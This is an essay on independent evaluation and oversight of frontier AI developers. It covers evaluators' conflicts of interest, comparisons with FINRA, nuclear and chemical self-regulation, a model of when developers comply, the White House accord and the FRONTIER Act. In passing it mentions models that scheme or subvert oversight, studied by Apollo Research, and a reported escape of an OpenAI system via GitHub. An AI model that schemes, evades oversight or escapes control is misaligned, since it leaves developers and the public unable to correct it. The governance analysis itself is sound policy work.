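Goodfire has financial ties to two frontier developers, and its work at OpenAI is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Anthropic took part in Goodfire's $50 million funding round in April 2025, according to SVDaily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025). In the summer of 2026, OpenAI explored buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, reports that there were several approaches and that Sam Altman joined the discussions. The price would have been more than four times Goodfire's February valuation of $1.25 billion, reported in PR Newswire's *AI Lab Goodfire Raises $150M at $1.25B Valuation*.

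The companies did not reach a deal. Goodfire's managers reportedly thought the company could be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several developers. Anthropic's investment of only $1 million matters little by comparison. But Goodfire has a strong reason to stay on good terms with the developers it hopes to sell to, and its owners know that one of them was recently prepared to pay billions for the company. These incentives matter less while Goodfire is helping engineers debug training than they would if OpenAI presented its work to the public as independent evidence of safety, when they would matter a great deal.

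OpenAI has held talks about buying Trail of Bits, a cybersecurity firm that audits software for outside clients, according to Protos' *OpenAI eyes security firm purchase amid office bugging scandal*. A developer that buys such a firm may well improve its own security, but the firm could no longer audit that developer independently, and rivals would hesitate to let it audit them.

An evaluator's professional ties to a developer can matter even when the evaluator has no prospect of selling it anything. Apollo Research has worked with OpenAI to test training methods designed to prevent scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Apollo will now judge whether OpenAI's training gave models an incentive to subvert oversight. The earlier work makes Apollo better qualified for this task, but may also make it slower to see faults in methods it helped study.

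### Shared donors and colleagues

Evaluators funded by donations avoid direct payment from the developer, but donations can create less visible ties. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that many of the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve members belong to a network that grew with money from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its resources and funds much of the work on AI risk. Wealthy people in this network invest in AI companies and also fund charities that support evaluators.

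Staff move among evaluators, developers and funders. Rajiv Dattani, for example, METR's former chief operating officer, sits on its board and was a founding adviser to Transluce. Page Hedley, who co-founded and runs another member organisation, Guidelight, has worked for OpenAI and for Longview Philanthropy, whose pooled funds also support METR.

Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if oil companies' investors funded the charities behind supposedly independent environmental inspectors. He then applies a test from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would have "materially less trust in the assessment". He anticipates the reply that some donors have given their shares to charitable vehicles and that former employees have sold theirs, but he answers that individual intentions do not settle the matter because the public has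 to trust the structure as a whole.

In a related criticism, David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. According to The Straits Times, METR replied that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. That policy rules out the most direct conflict of interest but does not address Bak-Coleman's main concern, donors who own shares in a developer.

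Bak-Coleman shows that the connections exist, but not that they changed a finding, and it isn't obvious which way they would bias one. A donor with shares in Anthropic might prefer a gentle report on Anthropic and a harsh one on OpenAI, while a donor who fears human extinction might welcome alarming reports about both. Shared donors may have more influence over which risks evaluators study than over what they find, since organisations that depend on the same few foundations are likely to study the subjects those foundations care about. Evaluators could address part of the problem by publishing their large donors' holdings in AI companies, so that readers could judge each conflict.

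### Possible remedies

Koivula and Tlaie propose a common fund that would both select and pay evaluators. Each leading developer might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, a contribution they estimate at roughly $10 million to $50 million per company in 2025. Even the lower figure would exceed the several million dollars a year that Brundage and colleagues estimate for their most demanding audits. Capital spending may be the wrong basis for contributions because a developer that rents its computers would pay less than one that builds data centres.

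The fund's governance matters more than the exact rate. If developers controlled the fund, they could collectively favour lenient evaluators, which would move the conflict of interest from one company to the whole industry. Koivula and Tlaie propose that an independent nonprofit run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. They suggest that the Frontier Model Forum could provide the initial money. SAFA could also provide it, but its founding companies should not then choose who receives the grants.

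Having a third party assign the evaluator deals with selection more directly. The third party could choose at random, or it could identify the evaluators qualified for a particular job and choose among them, taking conflicts of interest into account. The developer could object on listed grounds, such as a security risk, but could not reject a candidate for being too critical.

Rotation, which replaces an evaluator after a set period, is a weaker remedy on its own. Gujarat already had a three-year limit, but false reporting was still common because each plant chose the replacement. Rotation also loses knowledge. METR discovered the missing answer in Anthropic's employee survey only because it returned to a subject it had already reviewed. Long terms with overlapping teams would preserve more of that knowledge.

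Cooling-off periods can bar evaluators from joining the developer under review, which protects their independence, or from joining a rival, which mainly protects secrets. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes conflict disclosures and cool-off periods among its protocols. Long bans could deter good candidates, especially when developers can pay far more than a nonprofit.

Using several evaluators reduces dependence on any one of them. Anthropic expects developers to work with more than one at a time, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, and its agreement with Accenture is not exclusive. But a second evaluator can expose a lenient first one only if both examine the same question. OpenAI gave its four assessors different tasks, so their reports will allow few such comparisons.

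A developer acting alone can introduce rotation, a hiring ban or a second evaluator. It can also give up control over payment and selection, but this offers much less protection if the company can later take that control back.

| Remedy | What one developer can do alone | What requires a common body |
|---|---|---|
| **Pooled levy** | Give money to an independent fund without directing how it is spent | Make every developer contribute |
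| **Third-party assignment** | Let an outsider choose its evaluator | Stop developers from rejecting critical evaluators |
| **Rotation** | Change evaluators after a fixed term | Coordinate the changes so that developers do not compete for the same few teams |
| **Cooling-off period** | Refuse to hire its recent evaluators | Apply the same restriction to rival developers |
| **Several evaluators** | Give two teams the same question and equal access | Arrange repeat checks across all developers |

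### Too few qualified evaluators

All these remedies work better when there are enough evaluators to choose from. METR's website lists about 25 technical staff. If each of the six companies that signed the White House accord hosted one six-person team, like METR's at Anthropic or Apollo's at OpenAI, they would need 36 specialists. A second team at each company, to check the first, would bring the total to 72.

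Commercial firms can grow faster. Accenture's evaluation work draws on Faculty, which had more than 400 AI specialists when Accenture announced plans to buy it, according to eWeek's *Accenture Expands AI Capabilities With Faculty Acquisition* (2026). Faculty had also worked with OpenAI and Anthropic on AI safety. Most of its specialists presumably do work other than evaluation, and experience building AI for businesses does not automatically qualify someone to investigate a deceptive model.

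The commercial side also has much more money. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Spread evenly, their combined investment would be at least $400 million a year, or 40 times CAISI's budget. Donors have been generous to METR, but Koivula and Tlaie consider philanthropy too unpredictable to support the whole field. Much of the new capacity may therefore come from a partnership with an obvious conflict of interest, unless a pooled fund or a government pays to train evaluators elsewhere.

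The shortage also limits how strict the independence rules can be. Excluding everyone who has worked for a frontier developer would remove many of the people who know where to look for problems. A rule that excluded only people with a current financial interest would be more practical, but it would also have to cover shares in competitors, because an evaluator who owned OpenAI shares could profit from a harsh report on Google.

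## How similar arrangements have worked in other industries

Advocates of outside oversight for AI often point to industries that have had it for decades. Hassabis took FINRA, the brokers' regulator, as a model, and Amodei pointed to bank supervisors. Nuclear power and chemicals are two more comparisons. In all four industries, the results depended more on what happened to companies that ignored the rules than on how good the rules looked.

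### FINRA and American brokers

FINRA is a private, non-profit self-regulatory organisation, an industry-run body that writes and enforces rules for its members. It has about 3,200 member firms, with more than 630,000 registered representatives, according to its *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026). Members' fees provide most of its income, and its board includes representatives of member firms and the public.

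FINRA examines riskier firms more often. The longest gap between routine examinations used to be four years, but certain lower-risk firms now wait six, according to Reese's *Strengthening Our Exam Program Through Innovation and Transparency*. In 2025 FINRA carried out 970 routine examinations and worked on more than 6,500 examinations or investigations prompted by a specific concern. It gives each examination report only to the firm concerned, according to its *Examination Findings*, but publishes a yearly summary of its findings across the industry. Customers therefore learn little about a particular broker's examination unless it leads to a disciplinary case.

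In 2025 FINRA expelled one firm, suspended four, and barred 187 people from the industry. FINRA's *Key Statistics* records 19 expulsions in the previous five years. FINRA imposed $74.2 million in fines in 2025, according to its *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies*. More than a third of that came from a single $26 million fine against Robinhood Securities (InvestmentNews, *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers*, 2026).

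FINRA rarely expels firms, but the threat is serious because federal law requires virtually every firm that trades securities to join a registered association, and FINRA is the only one. An expelled firm therefore has to leave the business, as Sidley's *D.C. Circuit Enjoins FINRA from Expelling Member Before SEC Review* (2024) points out. For the same reason, a broker that dislikes its examiner cannot resign from FINRA and keep trading.

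FINRA in turn answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator. According to *Securities Regulation* (2024), a review by Congress's audit office, GAO, the SEC approves or rejects FINRA's proposed rules and inspects its operations. It began 21 inspections in fiscal years 2021 to 2023. The SEC also rechecks some of FINRA's examinations, and can do so when its staff find a problem at a broker that FINRA's examiners appear to have missed. The public review omits the SEC's specific findings about FINRA because the SEC classed them as sensitive.

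Courts have treated the SEC's role as essential. In November 2024 a federal appeals court barred FINRA from expelling Alpine Securities until the SEC had reviewed the decision. The judges thought it was probably unconstitutional for a private body to put a company out of business without prior government review. In June 2026 another appeals court confirmed FINRA's power over a firm owner who had never registered with it, but raised doubts about jury trials (InvestmentNews, *Court rules firm owner can't dodge FINRA, then flags jury-trial doubts*, 2026). In October a broker asked the Supreme Court to consider whether FINRA can impose fines through its own in-house procedure (Corso, *Justices Urged To Hear Case Targeting FINRA Enforcement*, 2026).

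FINRA's arrangement works mainly because membership is compulsory and a regulator supervises FINRA. Frontier AI has neither feature, so SAFA would be copying FINRA without them. FINRA also has 3,200 member firms, so it can expel one without endangering its budget, and in 2025 it granted its members $150 million in rebates. If a body with three founding companies expelled one of them, it might lose a third of its income and any claim to cover the frontier.

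### Design choices for an AI version

In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) considered which parts of FINRA an AI body should copy. They wrote on 23 July, before the White House plan stalled, that a FINRA-style body could be reasonable but that its design would determine whether anyone trusted it.

The first concern was who pays the overseer. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that issued bonds paid the agencies that rated them, and the crisis badly damaged public trust in the ratings. FINRA tries to limit its members' influence by giving public governors a majority on its board. Nguyen and colleagues warn that this safeguard may not last, because the public governors' own conflicts of interest can change and gradually shift the board's priorities.

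They would therefore separate three jobs from the start. One organisation would define what "safe" and "tested" mean, using no money from AI companies. Industry would pay for shared testing tools. Institutions with a record of serving the public interest would run the evaluations, perhaps pairing RAND's national security expertise with a civil-rights group such as the Center for Democracy & Technology. This would prevent a developer from using its contributions to influence what counts as a pass. But Nguyen and colleagues do not identify who would provide the neutral funding.

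Developers would also commit to funding and access, including access to internal models, in the same multi-year agreement, so that they could not quietly withdraw either. FINRA has less need for such a commitment because its members cannot leave without giving up their business.

FINRA's example doesn't show how an AI oversight body should handle secrets, because FINRA's examinations have never produced a national security secret. A body with early access to every frontier model would attract foreign spies. Nguyen and colleagues propose that a small group of intelligence officials help improve the tests without writing them. The body would publish unclassified ratings, give developers confidential findings, and classify the details of dangerous capabilities.

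The remaining proposals would make evaluation a profession with stable careers and conflict-of-interest rules, so that people do not treat it as a step towards a job at a developer, and would reserve seats on the body for allied governments and public-interest groups. Because the science of testing is immature, the body should also describe its early results as provisional and certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring instead of one model's score on one day.

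### How nuclear operators inspect one another

American utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, in which a reactor in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Every US utility with a nuclear plant is now a member, according to *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026). INPO monitors data from the plants continuously and sends teams to visit them. The teams include people who run other plants and so know where problems tend to occur. INPO gives each plant a confidential rating.

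The chief executives see how their plants compare. Claims Journal (2010) reported that they met several times a year and had to attend the meeting on plant evaluations, where those with poorly performing plants had to account for their plants' performance. Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, said he always knew what was happening at the company's two nuclear reactors in Michigan but was less clear about two of its coal units in Ohio.

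Ho Nieh, who chairs the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), told Camacho that INPO's assessments were "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". But INPO has no legal authority over the utilities, as GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1991) noted. Its influence has several other sources.

Insurers consider the practices of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) when deciding whether to cover a reactor and what to charge. Under the Price-Anderson Act, all utilities with nuclear plants must contribute if the cost of an accident at one plant exceeds that plant's own insurance. Devanney, a commentator on nuclear power, describes the plants as effectively one another's insurers and thinks a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get cover. Operators also share a political risk. The Fukushima accident in Japan set back nuclear power in the United States and prompted Germany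 to close all its plants.

The threat of action by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gives nuclear executives a reason to fix their plants even if they can endure embarrassment in front of other executives. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), quote the scholar Joseph Rees, who called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". They report that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) had twice chosen to show the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown.

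The record of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) looks good, but INPO's effect is hard to isolate. Research at MIT in 1998 modelled its influence and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. The United States has had no accident on the scale of Three Mile Island since INPO began. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules after 1979, and every US nuclear utility joined INPO, which leaves no non-member plants for comparison.

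The secrecy can also hide a regulator's failures from the public. Energy Daily's *Public citizen slams NRC on nuclear inspections* describes how the advocacy group Public Citizen obtained 56 INPO reports and evaluations and compared them with the NRC's assessments of the same plants. The group concluded that the NRC had failed to address problems INPO had raised in all eight areas it evaluated. Public Citizen was a critic of nuclear power, but if it was right, INPO's inspectors had identified the problems and the public had no way of knowing that the NRC had failed to address them.

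Frontier AI shares some of these conditions. A few large companies dominate it, their chief executives already talk to one another, and a disaster at one would probably bring restrictions on all. But developers have no shared liability for accidents and no regulator comparable to the NRC. They also compete much harder than nuclear utilities did. King and Lenox note that regulation had limited competition among the utilities. A utility in Michigan could therefore describe a faulty pump to one in Ohio without losing customers. An AI developer that explained in detail how its monitoring had failed might reveal useful information about its next product to a rival.

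Shared liability would be the most useful condition to copy. If Google had to help pay for a disaster caused by OpenAI's agents, it would have a direct financial reason to ask whether OpenAI could detect those agents.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

The American chemical industry tried self-regulation with much weaker pressure behind it. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association launched a program called Responsible Care, which every member had to adopt.

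The programme consisted of ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to work continuously on reducing waste, for example, but did not specify by how much. Members graded their own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". When King and Lenox wrote, the association had never expelled a member for failing to comply.

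King and Lenox studied whether Responsible Care members reduced pollution faster than other chemical companies. Since 1987, federal law had required manufacturing plants above a certain size to report their toxic emissions, whether or not they belonged to the association. They used these reports for 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Their data included 130 Responsible Care members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. Members were large companies and owned about a third of the plants.

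Simply adding up emissions would have been misleading, because a pound of arsenic does more harm than a pound of rubbing alcohol and a large plant usually emits more than a small one. King and Lenox therefore weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its size and type of product:

*relative emissions = actual emissions − predicted emissions*

The researchers standardised the differences between each plant's actual and predicted emissions to compare plants across the industry. A plant that emitted 130 units when its size and product predicted 100 would score badly, even if a much larger plant nearby emitted 500. The researchers then averaged the scores of each company's plants and measured how that average changed from year to year.

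Companies that polluted more than others in their part of the industry were more likely to join. After joining, they improved their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. The second result was not statistically significant in a stricter model that controlled for fixed differences between companies, so King and Lenox were cautious about concluding that the programme had made members worse. They were more confident that it had not made them better. Members might also have reported their emissions more fully than others at the start, which would have made them look dirtier than they were.

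Toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half across the industry over the period. A member could therefore have truthfully advertised a large reduction even if it had done no better than companies outside the programme. An AI industry body could easily make a similar claim, because models may become safer in some respects whether or not their developers join.

### What outside certification changed

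The industry responded to its critics by pointing to reforms. By 2002 it had replaced the codes with a new management system and added a security programme that required third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005 every member had to obtain outside certification of its management system.

*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) compared emissions at 821 plants inside and outside the programme between 1996 and 2010, and found that certification had no statistically discernible effect on average, although it should have made it harder to join only for appearances. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) also found no significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents at 1,136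 facilities over the same years.

There is some evidence that membership reduced accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001, before certification became compulsory, and estimated that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants each year, a 69% reduction. A different statistical method gave a much smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. The results may differ from those for emissions because an accident destroys a company's own equipment and injures its own workers, while most of the harm from routine pollution falls on other people. Companies would then have had their own reasons to use the safety advice.

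The programme may also have improved the industry's reputation more than its conduct. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one company harmed other chemical companies more after a major industry crisis, and less after the new self-regulatory institution formed. An industry body can therefore benefit its members even if it does little for the public.

King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need penalties imposed by "informed outsiders", people who can investigate a company and are not its competitors. The later studies suggest that outside checks are not enough if they cover the wrong thing. A certifier can confirm that a company has a procedure for reducing pollution without checking whether pollution has fallen. Similarly, an auditor can confirm that a developer followed its safety plan even if the plan is weak. In the Gujarat trial,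 by contrast, auditors measured the pollution itself, and a regulator could close the worst plants.

Researchers also needed measurable outcomes to discover that Responsible Care was not working. They could compare members with non-members because the government collected the same data from both. Frontier AI has no public register of this kind, so if SAFA started next year and achieved nothing, nobody outside the industry could repeat King and Lenox's analysis to show it.

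### Examiners and inspectors who work on site

Embedded evaluators most closely resemble the government staff who work permanently at large banks and nuclear plants. In the United States, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency assign teams of examiners to the largest banks. The examiners read internal risk reports, loan files and board papers, and question staff. The bank must give them what they ask for. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at the country's operating nuclear plants, normally at least two at each site. They walk around the plant, watch the control room and read the records of faults that workers have reported.

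Inspectors who are on site every day can notice small changes, but they can also become too sympathetic to the people they inspect. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to examine its failures. Beim's 2009 report described supervisors who deferred too much to banks and staff who were afraid to speak up. In 2012, the New York Fed dismissed Carmen Segarra, an examiner it had assigned to Goldman Sachs. She later released secret recordings of colleagues who seemed reluctant to confront the bank. The New York Fed rejected her allegations.

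Nuclear inspectors have missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten almost all the way through part of the reactor's steel lid. The plant had resident inspectors and belonged to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), whose members undergo peer review. The case shows that neither constant presence nor peer review guarantees that a serious problem will be found. The inspectors may have become too friendly with the operator, but they may instead have lacked time or overlooked the signs.

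The NRC has traditionally limited how long a resident inspector can stay at one plant, usually to seven years. Rotation protects inspectors' independence, but it cannot correct an agency whose leaders are too lenient. POGO's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a report by an advocacy group, quotes an NRC manager who complained in 1987 that the agency "did not have to buckle to industry pressure". The complaint was about the agency rather than its resident inspectors, but inspectors depend on their superiors to act on the faults they find. Most of the evidence about inspectors' closeness to companies comes from individual cases and internal reviews, so it cannot show how common the problem is.

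Legal power is the most important part of both systems. A bank cannot dismiss its examiners because it dislikes their questions, and a plant's owner cannot choose a more lenient inspector. METR's staff are at Anthropic only because Anthropic agreed to it, and METR, unlike a government examiner, depends on further invitations.

METR has one advantage over bank examiners, which is that it can publish its own conclusions about Anthropic. Bank examiners' ratings and reports are confidential, and even the bank usually may not publish them. Publication gives an evaluator without legal powers some way to apply pressure. It also lets outsiders judge whether the evaluator has become too lenient, which is hard to do with a bank examiner until a bank fails.

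### Does AI change too fast for these models?

A common objection to all these comparisons is that the older industries change slowly, while AI tests can become useless within months. A nuclear reactor runs for decades, and a rule against misusing a client's money does not become obsolete when a broker buys new software. FINRA's new six-year interval for low-risk firms would cover many generations of models, and a body that needed a federal agency to approve every new test would always be behind. Nguyen and colleagues accept part of this objection, so they would not certify a model based on a single test.

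INPO's current difficulties support the objection, because a change in technology has put its almost universal membership in doubt after more than 40 years. INPO developed its methods around large conventional reactors, but dozens of organisations, many of them startups with founders from the technology industry, now want to build new kinds. Of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors, Camacho found only one in INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Another, Oklo, backed by Sam Altman, hoped to join in 2026. An adviser to a third, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit fully to INPO's framework before the company knew how the NRC would oversee small reactors.

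FINRA has coped with rapid growth in market activity, processing an average of 315 billion market events a day in 2020 and 885 billion in 2025. But these were mostly the same kinds of orders and trades, which computers can check against known patterns of misconduct. A new AI model may be able to do something that no existing test was designed to detect.

Still, the objection mainly concerns the content of the tests. Without specifying any benchmarks, a law could require developers to join a body, admit its inspectors, report serious incidents and share liability for a disaster. These requirements would not become obsolete when a new model appeared. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) makes the related argument that lawmakers have concentrated too much on which rules to adopt and should also build institutions that can produce and update them. Its examples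 include registering frontier models and creating regulatory markets, in which private regulators compete to oversee companies under government supervision.

The speed of AI development is a more serious problem for peer review. INPO's inspectors can recognise a well-run plant because the nuclear industry has operated reactors for decades and has learned what goes wrong. No AI developer has comparable experience of supervising thousands of autonomous agents. A visiting team from a rival could establish that a company's monitoring matched the rest of the industry's, but that standard might be too low.

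## Sanctions, exit and legal backing

An outside reviewer may find that a developer's monitoring is too weak, but the developer still decides whether to fix it. Fixing it can delay a release or take engineers away from other work. The finding will change little unless the developer would lose more by ignoring the problem than by fixing it, and cannot avoid that loss by leaving the arrangement.

### A simple model of compliance

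Suppose a developer could release a model earlier by skipping a safeguard, and would gain *g* by doing so. An outside check has a probability *d* of detecting the omission. If it does, the finding becomes public with probability *q*, and publicity costs the developer *L* in lost customers and reputation. An industry consortium can add a sanction, *S*, such as a fine. A member can escape the sanction by leaving, but then forfeits *V*, the value of membership. It will choose whichever costs less, so a developer that cares only about these costs will keep the safeguard if

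*d × (q × L + min(S, V)) ≥ g*

where min(*S*, *V*) is the smaller of the two. The numbers below are purely illustrative. The gain from skipping the safeguard is 10, the chance of detection is 0.5, the chance of publication is 0.6, and publicity costs 20.

| Arrangement | Expected cost of skipping the safeguard | Does the developer comply? |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity alone | 0.5 × (0.6 × 20) = 6 | No |
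| Sanction of 15, membership worth at least 15 | 0.5 × (12 + 15) = 13.5 | Yes |
| Sanction of 15, membership worth 6 | 0.5 × (12 + 6) = 9 | No, because leaving is cheaper than accepting the sanction |
| Certain publicity, no sanction | 0.5 × (1 × 20) = 10 | Yes, but only just |

When membership is worth only 6, a harsher sanction achieves nothing. Even if the consortium threatened a fine of 50, the expected cost would still be 9. The consortium would do better to make membership worth at least 8, for example by persuading insurers or large customers to insist on it. SAFA's founders had not decided on sanctions when their plan became public, and they will also have to consider what a member would lose by leaving.

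Better access and stronger publication rights can make up for a weak sanction. If membership is worth 6 and evaluators raise the chance of detection from 0.5 to 0.6, the expected loss rises to 10.8, which is enough.

### What the model leaves out

Customers might take a developer's sudden departure from a consortium as a sign that it had something to hide. If that suspicion cost the developer another 4, leaving would cost 10 instead of 6, the total would rise to 11, and the developer would comply. The signal would be weaker if several members left together or if the developer had a respectable objection to the rules.

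METR's 2026 pilot allowed companies to leave quietly before a report appeared. A company that does this sends no signal and avoids the publicity. If membership is worth 6, the company's expected loss falls to 0.5 × 6 = 3.

The model also assumes that every finding is correct, but evaluators and developers can disagree in good faith about whether a safeguard is adequate. Suppose a check wrongly faults a careful developer 15% of the time. Keeping the safeguard then reduces the chance of a bad finding only from 50% to 15%. Even with the full sanction of 15, the expected saving is 0.35 × 27 = 9.45, so the developer does better by skipping the safeguard. Because unreliable tests weaken the incentive to keep safeguards, a consortium needs an appeal process to protect that incentive as well as to treat its members fairly.

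The gain from skipping a safeguard also depends on competitors, because an early release is worth more when a rival is about to launch. Some executives care about safety for its own sake, and an accident would harm the developer too. Nobody has measured these quantities for a frontier developer, so the model cannot predict whether a company will comply. It still helps in comparing pledges and laws, which change different parts of the calculation.

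### The White House commitment

Six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House on 29 September 2026. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes much of the accord's text. Each company promised internal controls, which must cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats and ensure that models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.

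The outside auditor assesses whether the controls and monitoring "are operating as intended". Each company designs its own controls, so weak controls could pass. The auditor reports to a committee of the company's board, and the quoted text does not require the findings to be published. Each company finds its own auditor, and only the company can hold back a release.

President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump told reporters that models are complex and very hard for outsiders to get into, which is in tension with the promise of outside audits. He named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that would deal with bad actors. Duball notes that he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against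 companies that deceive consumers. The omission matters because a company that publicly promises an independent audit and never has one might be engaging in deception.

In the model, the accord could improve detection but adds no formal sanction. If publicity were the only penalty, outside auditors would have to raise the chance of detection from 50% to about 83% before the developer complied. A company that withdrew would risk annoying the administration, which might matter a good deal if it wanted government contracts, but the harm would depend as much on the president's mood as on the company's conduct.

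An international pledge followed in November, when Canada, France, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed the "Paris call for AI safety and security" with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Cohere. According to BetaKit, the companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems when things go wrong. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments had not signed, and it was unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments. The shutdown promise goes further than anything in the White House text, but each company decides for itself when a danger is serious enough to shut a system down.

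### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The most developed federal proposal is the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July with two more sponsors from each party, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The House referred it to two committees, and Congress had not passed it by late November.

The bill's duties increase with a company's size. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It must publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents. A "large" developer has earned more than $50 million in the past three years and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It must also publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit of whether it follows that framework. A "very large" developer has earned more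 than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. It must also hire an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the Commerce Department.

These organisations would examine whether the framework was good enough, and not only whether the company followed it. They would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and would cover internal use of models as well as public releases. The process would run as follows:

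1. At least every six months, the verifier sends its report to the company and to a new Commerce official, the Under Secretary for AI Security, at the same time.
2. Within 14 days, the company tells the verifier how it has responded or will respond to any recommended corrections.
3. Within another seven days, the verifier gives a signed opinion on whether that response is adequate.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company sends the Under Secretary a summary that includes the opinion, and publishes a redacted version of the report.

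The government would receive the report at the same time as the company, so a company could not quietly end the assessment after reading an unfavorable draft. Companies could redact trade secrets and security information, but the Under Secretary could review redactions that seemed too broad. Both provisions address weaknesses in the current bilateral agreements.

The verifier must judge whether a company achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough protection for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. A verifier might have to weigh faster medical research against a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster, with little evidence of how large the benefit or the risk is. Two competent verifiers could reach opposite conclusions, and the company would choose which one to hire.

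The bill limits this problem by having the Under Secretary approve each verifier's methods and independence before granting a licence. A verifier would lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the company had ignored its advice. An evaluator working under a private contract faces no comparable penalty for leniency. But the bill would also protect verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct. Verifiers would therefore be accountable mainly to the Under Secretary, although Fathom, which supports the bill, wants a competitive market of verifiers who are "accountable for real-world outcomes".

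### Fines and emergency orders

A very large developer could face fines of up to $1 million per violation for each day it failed to hire a verifier, give the verifier access or respond to the verifier's report. A company just above the revenue threshold earns about $4.6 million a day, so the maximum fine for one continuing violation would equal more than a fifth of its daily revenue. For a company with ten times the revenue, it would equal about 2%.

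The bill sets no specific fine for a poor assessment. A company could accept the report, describe a feeble response, publish the verifier's criticism of it and still meet every deadline. The Under Secretary could require some corrections by rule, but the bill does not specify which. A bad finding would therefore affect a company mainly through publicity, unless the danger was extreme.

A verifier that found an "imminent catastrophic risk" would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days on a preliminary judgement. A final order, based on a written finding, could last 90 days and be renewed. Defying an order could cost a company $10 million per violation per day, and anyone who wilfully defied one could go to prison for up to ten years.

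The company could ask for a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Courts could review a final order, but they could intervene against a provisional one only on constitutional claims.

The risk must involve a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face incident caused far less harm, and probably no one could have shown in advance that it would cause that much. The bill's reporting rules would have been more useful. A developer would have 72 hours to report a loss of control once it had good reason to believe one had occurred. Officials might therefore have learned of OpenAI's GitHub escape sooner, but the public might not have, because the reports would be confidential.

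The bill would also make emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This responds to a real grievance, since US export controls led Anthropic to halt access to two models on 12 June 2026 and it could not restore access until 1 July, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. The FRONTIER Act would give companies clearer procedures, but an official who cited another ground, such as foreign access to American technology, might still be able to avoid those procedures.

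### The cost of overriding state law

The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing their own requirements on developers for catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets. A single national rule would spare developers from preparing several versions of the same report, but it would also leave everyone dependent on one federal department.

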